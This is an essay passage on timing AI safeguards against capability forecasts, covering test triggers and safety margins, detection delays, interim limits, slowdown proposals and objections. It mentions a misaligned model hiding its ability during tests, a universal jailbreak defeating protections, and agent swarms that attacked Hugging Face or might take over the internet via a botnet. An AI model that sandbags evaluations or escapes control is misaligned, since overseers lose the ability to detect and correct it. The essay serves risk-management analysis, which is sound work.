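But the decision doesn't require that much precision, because the developer should start now under every less precise forecast with the same median. Precision matters more for a safeguard that takes 2 months. Under the original forecast, the developer could wait about 3 months before starting it, and a better forecast might change that. If the lead time is also uncertain, the developer can start when there is a 5% chance that the latest start date, T − L, has passed.

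The rule assumes that harm grows in proportion to the delay, as it might if criminals misused a model month after month. But one unprotected week may be enough for an irreversible catastrophe. If any delay causes a fixed harm H, the developer should be ready when the monthly chance of the danger arriving, given that it hasn't yet arrived, reaches 1/H. With H at 1,000 units, the invented forecast reaches that chance in less than two months. However, nobody can justify a forecast so far into its tail, and there is no agreed H for human extinction.

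Even for smaller harms, people will disagree about k, because the company pays for having safeguards ready early, while the public bears much of the harm if they are late. A company that counts only its own losses might choose k = 4 and have safeguards ready after 8.4 months, while the public would prefer k = 99, which means having them ready after 3.5 months.

*Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency* (Karnofsky, 2024) describes a similar dilemma for policymakers. Premature rules could be badly designed and obstruct progress, while moving too slowly could mean tolerating high risk. Karnofsky recommends heavy investment in research on the risks and how to reduce them. Because he thinks this research could easily take decades to mature, he also wants companies to adopt rough commitments early and keep revising them. A developer can likewise start work on a safeguard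 early with the parts that need few resources, such as designs and prototypes. This shortens the remaining lead time, and the developer loses little if the danger turns out to be far away.

### Waiting for a test to trigger

A developer can wait for a test result before it starts work on a safeguard, rather than starting on a fixed date. If progress stalls, it never builds a safeguard it doesn't need. But *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Google DeepMind, 2025) points out that developers can't test constantly. They therefore design their tests to trigger early, with a safety buffer measured in months or in effective compute. Anthropic's first policy, for example, set a sixfold buffer in effective compute.

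With a 4-month doubling time and a test every 6 months, time horizons grow 2^(6/4), or 2.8-fold, between tests. The trigger must leave room for this growth and for further growth while staff build the safeguard. If I is the interval between tests and D the doubling time, the trigger should be below the danger level by a factor of

2^((I + L) / D)

The table gives this margin for a doubling time of 4 months.

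| Lead time | Tests every 6 months | Tests every month |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 3.4-fold | 1.4-fold |
| 6 months | 8-fold | 3.4-fold |
| 12 months | 23-fold | 9.5-fold |
| 5 years | 93,000-fold | 39,000-fold |

Suppose the danger begins when models can do month-long tasks (167 hours) half the time. If a safeguard takes 12 months to prepare and tests run every 6 months, work should start when models can do tasks of about 7 hours half the time. Models passed that point between Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.6. If the project takes 5 years, as RAND's highest security level might, work should start when models can do 15-second tasks half the time, even with monthly tests. Models passed that point somewhere between GPT-2 and GPT-4, when hardly anyone would have agreed to start.

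A developer that uses a trigger still has to forecast the doubling time, because the margin depends on it. If the doubling time falls to 3 months, the 12-month safeguard needs a 64-fold margin instead of 23-fold.

Some companies don't publish enough for outsiders to check the margin. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gives one developer a score of 10% for evaluation frequency. That developer says only that it may test more often, or adjust the level that triggers an alert, if its safety buffer becomes inadequate. It doesn't explain how large the buffer is or what determines the interval between tests. *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (2025) recommends testing both at the danger level and within a margin of it. It also recommends that evaluators agree on the threshold when they design the test, so that they don't debate it once they have the results.

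Even with a good margin, tests can notice a crossing late. Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024), in *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities*, built a mathematical model of the delay. They rank tests by the severity of the danger each can detect. If the tests detect danger at a constant rate q per unit of capability, and a model is x units past the threshold, the chance that they have still missed the crossing is

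e^(−q · x)

In the example, capability rises by one unit per step. A strong set of tests (q = 2) detects that capability has crossed the threshold half a step late on average. A weak set (q = 0.5) misses the crossing almost 10% of the time and otherwise detects it an average of 1.5 steps late. Its miss rate rises to 40% if evaluators run out of tests for more severe dangers soon after the threshold.

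The numbers are illustrative, and a step has no fixed length. If a step represents the 4 months between new models, the weak tests delay the start of work on the safeguard by 6 months, and the margin should include that delay too. Bova and colleagues advise evaluators to split their budget between tests near the models' current ability and tests of more severe dangers. They also warn that staff facing a deadline may dismiss the first warning as a false alarm.

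Better tools can use up a safety margin without any new training. Barnett and Thiergart cite a test in which GPT-4 Turbo at first exploited only 5% of the memory errors in software. With tools from a later project, Naptime, it exploited 71% on the first attempt and all of them when allowed several attempts.

Triggers work best for safeguards that a developer can put in place quickly. In *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025), a developer keeps testing its protections after release. If a test predicts too much risk, the developer must improve the protections or restrict access within a month. In one simulation, the risk exceeds the limit three months after the appearance of a universal jailbreak, which defeats the protections on nearly any request. That gives the developer two months to notice the problem and one to fix it. The paper acknowledges that the one-month deadline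 is arbitrary, but this kind of trigger could work because the developer has time to respond before the risk exceeds the limit.

A developer could therefore use triggers to decide when to restrict access or stop a training run, and schedule slower work on security, monitoring and alignment by date. New test results would still help the developer revise those dates.

### When the safeguard will be late

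If a safeguard won't be ready in time, the developer can put more people on it, limit what the model may do in the meantime, or slow down.

Restricting release protects against misuse by customers. In September 2026 OpenAI decided not to release Astra's successor after it did worse on safety tests, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in Exame's *Cientista-chefe da OpenAI propõe limite até IA ser mais segura* (2026). But an unreleased model can still be stolen, or cause harm from inside the company, as OpenAI's internal research model did at Hugging Face.

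Interim limits can also cover internal use. Anthropic now waits 14 days before using a new model to improve future ones (Gangwar, *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks*, 2026). Amodei has suggested that the law might require 60 to 90 days (Common Dreams, *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*, 2026). If a company takes six months to get from one model to the next, a 14-day wait adds 8% to that time, and a wait of 60 to 90 days adds a third to a half. The real slowdown would be smaller, because researchers could keep working with the previous model. Two weeks is about enough time for METR to measure a time horizon, but far too little to build most safeguards.

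OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wants companies to agree not to exceed a common limit until they reach a milestone in understanding and monitoring AI. *OpenAI scientist proposes industry AI limits tied to model intelligence metric* (2026) describes his proposal of 22 November, which Altman supports. Pachocki would base the limit partly on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts the next piece of text (lower is better). Exame notes that he has not specified a limit and that no companies have agreed to one.

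Perplexity would be a poor limit by itself. According to thezvi, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, OpenAI's figures show little difference in perplexity between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came almost three years later. Nearly all the progress in between came from later stages of training and from reasoning models, which perplexity doesn't measure. Companies also use different data and divide up text differently, so their scores aren't directly comparable. Pachocki therefore wants to combine perplexity with other measures.

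The remaining option is to slow development. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argued in September that developers must slow down so that safety work can keep up. His two reasons were how fast AI was helping to build better AI and the attack on Hugging Face. He worried that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm of agents might be able to take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

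Amodei thinks a pause would have made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much about the dangers. With current models, he believes "an extra year or two" of alignment work could greatly reduce the risk. He proposes that independent evaluators work inside the companies, that democratic countries coordinate limits on progress, and that the United States then seek agreement with authoritarian governments.

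In his November essay, Amodei still called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first and because AI has great benefits. But he did announce the delay of at least six weeks to Anthropic's next training run. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the more than 100 people moved to safety work came from the teams that make models more capable. Moving them could therefore speed up work on the safeguards and also delay the dangerous capabilities.

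The invented forecast shows how much extra time a delay would have to provide. Under that forecast, a developer that starts work today on a safeguard that takes 12 months has a 40% chance of finishing too late.

| Delay in reaching the danger | Chance that the safeguard is late |
|---|---|
| None | 40% |
| Six weeks | 32% |
| Seven months | 4% |
| One year | 0% |

A six-week delay helps a little, while a one-year delay would be enough for any safeguard that actually takes 12 months. The table assumes that a delay postpones the danger by the same amount. But if competitors keep going, one company's delay postpones only the danger from its own models.

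Some people want Amodei to go further. Representative Greg Casar wrote in a post quoted by Common Dreams that AI too powerful for humans to control must be banned, and he and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill that would ban it. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi thinks America's lead over China is larger than Amodei suggests, which weakens one of the main arguments against a pause. He also finds no explanation of why Amodei believes AI can be built safely, or how Amodei would discover that it can't.

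*AI as Normal Technology* takes the opposite view. It compares AI to electricity and the internet, predicts that its largest effects will take decades, and argues that people can remain in control without drastic policies. If this view is right, drastic measures would make things much worse. In the ready-date rule, each early month would then do a lot of harm, so k would be lower. But the essay's slow timetable applies to AI's effects on the economy and society, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face could do so without businesses adopting them first.

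In *Should we "pace" AI self-improvement?*, Fist and Khan suggest a way to act without settling this dispute. They warn that slowing AI could delay new cures and other benefits, but they want the United States to prepare ways to slow it in case the risks prove serious. They favour steps that would do little harm if the risks turn out to be overblown, and measuring capabilities is a good candidate.

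### Whether alignment proves easy or hard

The case for measurement doesn't depend on a particular view of alignment. It can be set out in six premises and a conclusion:

1. Nobody yet knows how hard it will be to align much more capable models.
2. If alignment is easy, developers still have to apply the methods in time, and they still need to prevent theft and misuse.
3. If alignment is hard but possible, researchers need time, and developers need to know how much time to buy.
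4. If researchers can't solve alignment in time, developers must stop before the danger, and they need to know where it begins.
5. In each case, better measurement can change what developers or governments do.
6. Measurement is cheap compared with the decisions it could improve.
7. So measurement is worth doing before anyone knows how hard alignment is.

The second premise is the easiest to defend, since a thief could retrain even a perfectly aligned model to help them. But accurately predicting when safeguards must be ready won't help a developer that neglects the ones it already has. OpenAI, for example, did not connect its monitors to its cyber tests.

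For the third, *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* argues that safety work takes time even if AIs do most of it. If AI speeds up capability and alignment research equally, both T and L shrink. A developer with 12 months to do 18 months of work is 6 months short. If both kinds of research double in speed, it has 6 months to do 9 months of work and is 3 months short. If only capability research doubles in speed, it has 6 months to do 18 months of work and is 12 months short. To choose between carrying on and slowing down, the developer has to measure how much AI speeds up each kind of research.

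The fourth premise is harder to rely on. Barnett and Thiergart accept that a test can mark the deadline for acting, but warn against waiting until then. A badly misaligned model might hide its ability, so tests may be least reliable when stopping matters most. Developers would then have to stop well before their tests showed danger.

The value of better measurement depends on the lead time. A 5-year security project needs to start now under almost any forecast, but a government can still use a forecast to decide whether to help with the project or slow AI development until the project is finished. *AI as Normal Technology* also makes reducing uncertainty a major policy goal, so one can reject Amodei's remedy and still support measurement.

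### Four objections

A date can be useful even if nobody can build the safeguard yet, although Amodei once questioned the value of a pause on similar grounds, asking "what would you do with the extra time?" Part of the answer is that a developer can decline to train or use the dangerous model, which takes no new science. The date also indicates how long researchers have to find a method before that becomes necessary. But if no method exists and nobody is willing to stop, the date doesn't prevent anything.

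One objection is that nobody is bound to act on the measurements. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its unconditional commitment to wait for safeguards, and thezvi doubts that mandatory tests and audits will have enough "teeth". He adds that evaluators inside the companies don't get the full employee-like access they were promised. Laws take time to pass, and Amodei acknowledges legal obstacles to some forms of coordination between companies, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. The Information's *OpenAI’s ‘Pacing 2.0’ Problem* describes how hard it is to get all the leading developers to agree on how to slow down.

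Measurement doesn't compel anyone, as the objection says, but a law or an agreement that limits dangerous capabilities needs some way to tell when a company has exceeded the limit. Barnett and Thiergart are sceptical of tests as proof of safety, but still see test results as common reference points for such decisions. Companies also sometimes act without being forced to, as Anthropic did when it delayed its training run.

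Publishing measurements could also encourage competition, because a company that learns it is behind may shorten its safety tests to catch up. Pachocki, whom thezvi quotes, concedes that publishing perplexity gives competitors a clearer picture of OpenAI's position, but thinks the need for shared safety measures outweighs this. Companies already advertise their benchmark scores, so another score probably adds little pressure. Details of how a company sped up its research are more sensitive. The company can show them to evaluators in confidence, but the public then has to trust the evaluators' judgment, as with METR's report on Anthropic.

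Finally, people who measure capabilities could work on safeguards instead. Suppose better measurement reduces the spread in the invented forecast from 0.6 to 0.3. If the developer can choose its ready date, the expected loss from being early or late falls from 12.6 units to 8.1, where one unit is the loss from having the safeguard ready a month early. The better measurement is then worthwhile if it costs less than 4.5 units. METR's investigation of Anthropic needed only a small fraction of the staff that Anthropic moved to safety work.

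The objection is stronger when a safeguard is already late. The developer should usually start at once whatever the next test result is, so extra staff will do more good building the safeguard than refining the estimate of T. Staff can still improve the estimate of L with almost no effort by recording when each safeguard project starts, when it is due to finish and when the safeguard actually works.
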